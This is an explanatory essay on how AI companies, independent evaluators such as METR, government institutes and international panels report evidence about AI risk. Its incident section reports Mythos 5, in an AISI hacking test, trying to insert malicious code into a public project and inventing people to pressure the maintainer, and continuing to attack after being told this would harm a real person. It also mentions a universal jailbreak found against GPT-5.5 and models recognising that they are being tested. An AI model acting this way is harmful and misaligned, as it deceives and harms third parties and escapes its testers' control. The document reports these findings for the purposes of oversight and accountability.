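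Anthropic's reason for the cut is hard to assess because the cut serves both the public and the company. If a method for speeding up AI research spread, the industry might move faster than its safety work, and Anthropic would also lose part of its lead. Brinsa reports that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

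### The threshold, five days later

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended offering document filed for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because it counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. The wording also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that its August statement had been wrong. METR had called it plausible that the company was already past the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not one of the investigators, had read their assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed it already.

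Someone who saw only the two public statements would think that Anthropic had gone from "not yet" to "met" in 88 days. Part of that change is real, because the models improved and METR had studied new data. Part of it came from basing the judgment on how fast the company expected progress to be instead of how fast research was going. The private August report also shows that Anthropic's estimate was already much closer to the threshold than the public knew. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and the rules on disclosing risks to investors gave it a strong legal reason to be clear. No comparable duty had required it to tell the public in August how close its estimate was.

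### From the assessment to the headline

The Associated Press covered METR's assessment the day it appeared. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried the agency's story, with a one-sentence description saying that, according to an independent monitoring group, Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

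That is a fair short version of the central estimate, and "around" preserves some of the uncertainty. But it replaces "improving on well-specified tasks" with "developing", which could also mean releasing models twice as often, and it omits the range from 1.3 to 3. The comparison with "a year ago" is slightly wrong, since METR's earlier period ended in October 2025 and the faster trend had begun by November. Neither the headline nor the description mentions the redactions, although the Associated Press reported McCandlish's response to them.

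The headline contains no number, and "amid slowdown calls" suggests a company ignoring its critics, although Anthropic's own chief executive had made the best-known of those calls. The contrast is a legitimate subject for a news story, but METR was measuring how fast the models were improving, not whether the company should slow down.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) shows that a headline can include caveats. "Anthropic models advance 1.9 times faster in tests, but company restricts study evidence" mentions both the limitation to tests and the missing evidence, but its figure looks more exact than "about twice" and comes without its interval. Specialists simplify too. Mowshowitz's summary, for example, gives the range from 1.3 to 3 but labels it "CI", for confidence interval, although METR had offered it as a judgement about what would not surprise the team.

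Anthropic and the news outlets mostly changed the finding in different directions. In February and August, Anthropic's public wording made its AI look less able to speed up research than the underlying material did. Either a commercial interest in avoiding alarm or a sincere belief that the estimate was too high could explain this, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Caution is a weaker explanation, because a cautious risk report would normally lean towards the higher figure. The outlets made METR's estimate look more certain or broader than it was, and lack of space is enough to explain that.

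| Version | What it kept | What it dropped or changed | What could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February report | The survey and its overall result | Counted a missing answer as a no; left out that the lowest option was "below 50%" | Brevity or commercial interest |
| Anthropic, public August report | Research is significantly faster, but by less than two | How close the private estimate was to two, and that exceeding two was plausible | Commercial interest, or doubts about the estimate |
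| Axios, August | Signs of acceleration | Faster research became more able models, and the danger became misuse | Brevity |
| METR, November assessment | The central estimate, its range and the benchmark figures | Most of the most informative evidence, at Anthropic's request | Commercial interest, and caution about helping other developers go faster |
| Anthropic, November filing | The threshold is met | Relied on expected progress, leaving open whether the company had crossed the line earlier | Legal caution or commercial interest |
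| Scripps News, headline and description | About twice as fast, according to an outside group | The kind of task, the range, the exact comparison period and the redactions | Brevity |
| Radar Digital, headline | The 1.9 figure, the limitation to tests and the withheld evidence | The interval around 1.9 | Brevity |

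## How independent are the evaluators that report on AI companies?

After Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the November assessment, readers had to rely on METR's judgement. The value of that judgement depends on METR's skill and its ties to the companies it studies. An evaluator may need a developer's permission to see a model or publish a finding, and it may take the developer's money or employ people whose friends work there.

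### What METR has had to accept

METR's earlier agreements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI. Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a document METR did not intend as formal oversight. But few people who read in a newspaper that an independent group had tested GPT-5 would have known that the report was not meant as formal oversight.

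The public also can't see much of an evaluator's influence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR explained that it had read the report's full text, interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to its own checklist of assurances. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version raised 3 and 9 after Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. The public got a better risk report and a milder review, with little sign of what had been wrong at first.

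METR tried to be more independent in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the company used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could use. METR then wrote a public report that no company had the right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

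Any company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information. Companies could have details removed or made anonymous too. METR mentioned these redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective call, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR said it made these concessions because its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". For the same reason, it offered the silent exit and was less inclined to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

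A Substack commenter on the report concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems true of any voluntary arrangement. The commenter also wrote that METR had dropped the unflattering claims to protect its relationships, but METR said it dropped them because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

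METR stands by its conclusions. It said companies had removed nothing important to those conclusions, apart from what it flagged in the report, and that it had more access and editorial freedom than in any earlier project of this kind. It also warned that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. This defence is credible, but outsiders cannot check whether METR demanded stronger evidence for claims that would annoy a company than for claims that would please one.

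The terms did not improve steadily after that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions. The review was also fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report.

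That review appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a new arrangement with METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require some redactions.

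| METR's work | What the company could do | What readers could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review the text before publication and have material removed | A METR employee listed the cuts |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withdraw silently; remove or anonymise its own private information | METR noted only the cuts it judged highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | METR disclosed the veto and said Anthropic had redacted nothing |
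| Two documents on Anthropic's research speed, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them |

A veto matters even if the company never uses it. If Anthropic had blocked a review, the public might never have learned that METR wrote one, so readers cannot tell from published reviews how often companies block them. The right to redact non-public information is milder, but nearly everything worth reporting from inside a developer is non-public.

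### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators employee-like access in September, after Anthropic's pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors later that month, including that assessors give the company time to fix problems before they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would work inside the company.

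| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
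| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of the conditions an evaluator works under. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

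Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is more serious for the public because Transluce's public report will cover only models that OpenAI has already released, and a warning about an unreleased model would give people more time to prepare.

Apollo cannot publish anything based on its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would probably most discourage employees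 who have something alarming to report.

Other terms protect Apollo's freedom to speak. OpenAI may not demand that Apollo cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. This right lets readers know that evidence is missing, although they still cannot see it.

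All of this falls short of the access Altman promised, and Transluce says so about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz thought the four were good choices and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but he saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

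### Who pays

Companies normally pay the accountants who audit them, but METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded mainly by donations. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August, METR's *Updates* reported that the organization had secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

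METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so refusing cash while accepting millions of dollars' worth of tokens does not make METR independent. Losing the tokens would hurt METR, which uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, but it could presumably buy many with its $71 million in new commitments. Developers have more leverage over METR through access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy.

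METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its reports on particular models or groups of models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

Gyges also traces an indirect link between METR and Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the organisation from which METR grew and, more recently, a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where that money would end up, but concedes there is no proof. The link is too indirect to show that investors influence METR's findings. Still, the ban on donations described on METR's website covers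 AI companies' employees and does not mention their investors.

Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also names as an evaluator, is harder to judge because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

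Readers can only weigh an evaluator's ties to AI companies if they know about them. METR's confidentiality policy (METR, 2026) has six levels, from public to restricted to a few insiders. It covers METR's funding and its relationships with developers, as well as secret models. Keeping a model's name secret before release can be justified, but secrecy about funding is harder to defend, as another evaluator discovered.

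### The dispute over FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index in METR's November assessment, launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

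In January 2025 it also came out that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

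Epoch then published who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. It also withheld the solutions to a set of 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could run a cleaner test. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and probably had less computing power to work with, so the result is not evidence of cheating. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the secrecy gave people good reason to doubt a December score that OpenAI may have earned honestly. Early disclosure would have done Epoch very little harm, though it might have lost Epoch the contract.

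### Friends, colleagues and shared beliefs

Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from an audit after living with or dating someone at the client. Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail that test, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky in some of its early work. He used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Anthropic's president.

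People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Tom Cunningham, the economist who warned colleagues when he left OpenAI that rigorous analysis was in tension with advocacy, is now on METR's technical staff. Such moves can help evaluators because former insiders know what to ask for. They can also make people more careful about offending a past or future employer. OpenAI's rules for the new pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a required wait before moving from one side to the other.

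AI companies may want to buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own. That speaks well of its motives, but an evaluator still has a lot to gain from staying on good terms with a company that might make another offer.

Shared beliefs are harder to disclose than money, and they may lead evaluators to overstate risk rather than understate it. METR exists to study whether developers are on track to lose control of their models, and presumably many of its donors share that worry. If the danger turned out to be small, METR's work would matter less. Its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down shows that it will publish results that don't suit its general view, but beliefs also affect which questions people ask. All four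 assessments at OpenAI deal with model misbehavior or ways to detect it, and none covers jobs or people who become dependent on chatbots.

METR also helped create the rules it now applies, having developed an early version of the approach behind capability thresholds, which many developers have since adopted. That experience makes it well qualified to judge whether a company has crossed a threshold, but it may also make METR less inclined to question whether thresholds are a good idea.

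It is difficult to tell from METR's record whether these ties have made it too gentle. METR published its opinion that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and later found it plausible that the company had crossed its own threshold by July. A captive evaluator would be unlikely to do either. But in both cases, and in the 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. An honest evaluator would report this if the risk really was low, but so might one that felt free to criticise a company's reasoning and not to reach a verdict that could stop a product launch.

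Gyges' other objections concern the imbalance of power between METR and Anthropic. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, so Gyges is right on this point. However, the comparison is mostly Anthropic's, and METR has previously said that it did not mean to claim to have audited anybody.

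### Show the evidence or give a verdict?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. If METR, the evaluator where Cotra works, did this, readers could form their own judgement on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on METR's, though they would still have to trust that it was not lying.

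Cotra expects three benefits from this. Developers could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain less than employees do from moving fast, could play a substantial part in setting standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

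The main argument for letting evaluators base verdicts on private evidence is that companies would probably show them less if they insisted on publishing everything they saw. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them report evidence and reasoned conclusions. A verdict based on more evidence, some of it private, may be more accurate than one based only on the little that companies would allow evaluators to publish. Most citizens could not assess the raw evidence anyway.

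Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls this approach "evidence-laundering" because it turns private evidence into a publishable conclusion. Shlegeris does not mean the term as an accusation and plans to find a less negative one. The term applies when a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report does not state. For example, an evaluator who reports only that a company's monitoring seems fine, based on private facts, is asking readers to accept a judgement, whereas one who reports that the company reviews 5% of its models' actions is asking them to believe a fact.

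METR's November assessment did some of both. Shlegeris also notes that evaluators sometimes keep their own secrets, as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute do when testing for dangerous capabilities. Besides leading to redaction, private access gives evaluators a reason not to compare companies, because companies are less willing to share information with someone who will use it to rank them against competitors. METR's decision to discourage such comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report is consistent with this. The comparisons would have been useful to a citizen choosing between products or a legislator wondering which company to worry about.

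Someone replying to Shlegeris brought up Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about fraud at Enron because the client was too valuable to lose. Shlegeris found this conflict of interest concerning, but thought Redwood mostly avoided it because it could survive losing its official relationships with developers. METR depends on those relationships much more.

Evaluators also disagree about what to investigate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then verify or disprove. Apollo is assessing four such claims at OpenAI, including one that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer. Cotra thinks most companies' claims are still too vague for this, and would rather have investigators look for evidence on whatever questions seem important. Apollo's method gives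 the public a clearer answer, since a claim either holds up or doesn't. But an evaluator who starts from a company's claims may miss risks the company didn't mention.

Cotra has the better argument about how to build trust over time, because outsiders can't tell which evaluators are good from their verdicts alone. But full openness is unlikely. Even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra offers as a fairly successful example, included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code. When evidence has to stay private, the next best option is for evaluators to state exactly which conclusions depend on it.

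Publishing the evidence helps even though citizens will rarely read it, because people with different interests and employers can check it. Citizens then no longer have to trust a single organisation that depends on the AI company for future access.

### Do they write for citizens?

METR says it publishes so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. Parts of its work are accessible to the public. The Frontier Risk Report uses terms familiar from detective series, assessing whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment". It explains that this means a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

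Most of the writing is for specialists. Cotra's case for transparency is mainly about researchers at other companies and scientists outside the companies. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR graded the reasoning behind two of the company's three main safety claims as "Non-critical". By METR's definition, this meant the reviewers had found at least one significant problem, but none they thought would change the main conclusion. A lay reader would probably take the grade to mean that nothing much was wrong.

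## Can governments and international scientific panels explain the evidence?

Public bodies have more reason than private evaluators to write for ordinary citizens, who pay for the work and can vote out the people in charge. They don't sell AI models, and some have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that helps them judge what a model's abilities mean. But governments also want their countries to have successful AI companies, keep much of what they learn secret, and usually need a developer's permission to test its strongest models.

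### What Britain's testers publish

The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and the institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years. In December 2025 it published its first overview for the public, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

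Parts of AISI's reporting explain the evidence well because they cover both what models can do and what they have not been seen to do. For example, AISI reports that models' success rate in tests of self-replication, or copying themselves to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that nobody has yet seen a model try this spontaneously.

Other figures are easy to misread. AISI's summary reports that models score up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on open-ended science questions, but omits that the experts scored only 38% on the biology set. A score 60% higher than that is about 61%, which is impressive but well short of full marks.

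In another experiment, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. The AI group's odds would then have been 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate. AISI does not give either group's success rate alongside the ratio, though two percentages would have been clearer.

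AISI does not disclose the details of its most dangerous tests, in case someone misuses them, and few people would object to that. It also chose not to compare models or developers. It tested two models released six months apart and found that one's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort to get around as the other's, but its summary doesn't name the models. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school or a hospital would want to know which one had the stronger safeguards.

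The report has also become dated. It says the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the length doubled every few months and the pace had quickened. In late October, AISI's website still featured the December 2025 report at the top of the page and left the newer findings in a long list of blog posts.

Those posts are more likely to name specific developers and models. In September, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. Both claims can be true because the tests differed, but a citizen who relied on OpenAI's summary would have missed AISI's less favourable finding.

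### Testing by invitation

AISI's access to American models depends on voluntary agreements. As a trusted partner, it can test a model with the developer's safety filters switched off to see what the model can do. But it cannot require a company to submit a model or to wait for the results.

AISI rated GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, the strongest model it had tested on individual hacking tasks. In six hours, its experts also found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on any request of the kind tested. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but AISI could not properly check the final version. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

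Hashim added that the new safeguards might be fine. The criticism is still fair, because most people who hear that a government institute tested a model will assume it tested the version on sale.

The British government also hopes for investment from these companies, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services, and AISI has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. None of this shows that AISI has softened a result.

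### How the American tests became secret

The American institute was quite open at first. In late 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the public could read about both evaluations. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In May 2026, CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that companies may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that the tests take place in classified settings. CAISI had already renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's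 priorities, according to MeriTalk.

A month later the White House reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to The Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. The order made the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly responsible for a classified testing process. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third.

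On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished five weeks later. Americans could not learn how well a model had done or what it had to do to pass.

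The findings that remain public tend to suit American industry. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) praised CAISI for publicly showing how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. That finding may well be right, but a government that publishes test results for its rivals' models and classifies those for its own companies' models will give its citizens a lopsided picture.

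CAISI's independence has since weakened further. After President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News.

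No law prevents this, because Congress has not set the centre's duties in law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. AISI is part of a government department, so its openness also depends on ministers.

### When the tester has the accident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

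AISI now had to explain a risk that it had helped to create, and its *Incident Report* includes a good deal that reflects badly on it:

- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the activity had begun on 25 July.
- Some instructions were wrong, so that the agent believed it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits.
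- It had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable, and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI presents the incident more favourably than the facts support. It describes itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and says the behaviour surfaced in "a controlled evaluation", although the agents had sent messages and files to strangers. It also says, correctly, that the overwhelming majority of the 122 test runs went as intended, since the trouble occurred in only ten. But nine of those ten involved Mythos 5, which made only 43 of the runs, so about one in five of that model's runs went wrong. Some of those runs were connected, because later agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left for them, but a reader worried about Mythos 5 would still want to know its failure rate.

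Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* had a blunter headline, yet called the 35-page technical report "admirably thorough", which seems reasonable. AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it tightened its security, and resumed most of its work around the start of October.

AISI has an interest in whether the test or the model is blamed for the incident. In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added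 a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence that the test's design was not the only cause. They come from AISI's own staff, who say that better-secured tests are essential regardless of how a model behaves.

AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts but wrote separate analyses. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models noticing that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic would benefit more if training were the explanation, so a second opinion from people who don't sell the model is useful.

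AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review, a somewhat awkward choice because AISI helps to fund METR.

### A report that governments cannot edit

International panels review other people's findings rather than running their own tests, which makes them slower but less dependent on any one company's goodwill. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio led its 96 experts, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition in February 2026.

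Governments, the European Union and the United Nations nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Companies and campaign groups also comment, and reviewers of the first edition included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The chair and the writers decide which comments to accept, so neither an official nor a company can force a change.

This independence proved useful in 2026, when the second edition was published even though, according to TIME, the United States had declined to back it. The refusal presumably reduced the report's influence in Washington somewhat, but if publication had required unanimous approval, it could have blocked the report.

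Where experts disagree, the report mostly describes the disagreement instead of giving a middle position. For example, the 2025 edition said that some experts found loss of control over AI implausible, others expected it, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. But it didn't say how many experts held each view, so readers could not tell an even split from a few dissenters.

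The 2026 edition has an executive summary and a longer summary for policymakers. The executive summary keeps the main kinds of risk and the warning that models increasingly recognise tests. It leaves out most of the references and much of the detail about how strong the evidence is for each finding. Shorter updates between editions, beginning in October 2025, help keep the material current. All of this is written for governments. A patient citizen could follow the summary but would find little in it about particular companies or products.

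### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, but does not recommend particular policies. Its remit excludes military uses, so it cannot assess one of the dangers citizens are most likely to ask about.

The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members serve three-year terms as individuals. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but a disclosed conflict does not necessarily keep someone off the panel. Minkara notes that some members come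 from governments and the private sector.

The panel published its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. Severe risks from frontier models are only part of the report's subject. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* led with the unequal sharing of AI's benefits, which matters more to many UN member states than those risks.

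The UN also wrote a short version for the general public. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), points out in one sentence that the companies developing AI carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. A newcomer needs to know this before reading a reassuring test result.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was less careful at the launch. He said the realities in the report, such as AI's unequal benefits, were now ["independently verified, and impossible to set aside"]. That is too strong for a preliminary review of other people's research. Bengio co-chairs this panel and leads the other report, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

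### What happens when governments approve the wording

The IPCC, the climate panel, gives governments much more power. Scientists write its full reports, but government delegates must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. The scientists attend those talks and can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries*, found that recent IPCC summaries for policymakers grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval. In the one summary they followed from start to finish, the scientists made most of the changes before the final meeting, often to make the text clearer or more rigorous. Changes at the meeting had more to do with usefulness to policymakers, the choice of examples and fine points of expert judgement.

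The exceptions were politically sensitive passages, which shrank when governments could not agree. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group. The figures stayed in the full report, but few people outside the field would have looked for them there. So the main danger of approval seems to be omission rather than falsehood. But approval also makes it harder for governments to dismiss a summary, because their own delegates accepted it.

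Approval does not make the summaries easy reading. Barkemeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic Analysis of IPCC Summaries for Policymakers and Associated Coverage*, found that they were much harder to read than newspaper coverage and had hardly improved over the years. They used the Flesch score, in which a higher number means easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

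Mach and colleagues found the summaries about as readable as other professionally edited scientific assessments. The two results are compatible, because a text can be typical of official assessments and still be hard for a newspaper reader to follow. The readability formula also ignores meaning, so "The risk is low" scores extremely well even if it tells a reader little.

| | Who writes it | Power of governments over the text | How often it appears |
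|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Scientists, whom governments and observer organisations nominate | Approve the policymakers' summary line by line | Every five to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts under an independent chair | Comment only | About once a year, with shorter updates |
| UN panel on AI | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Choose the members, but do not approve the text line by line | Once a year |

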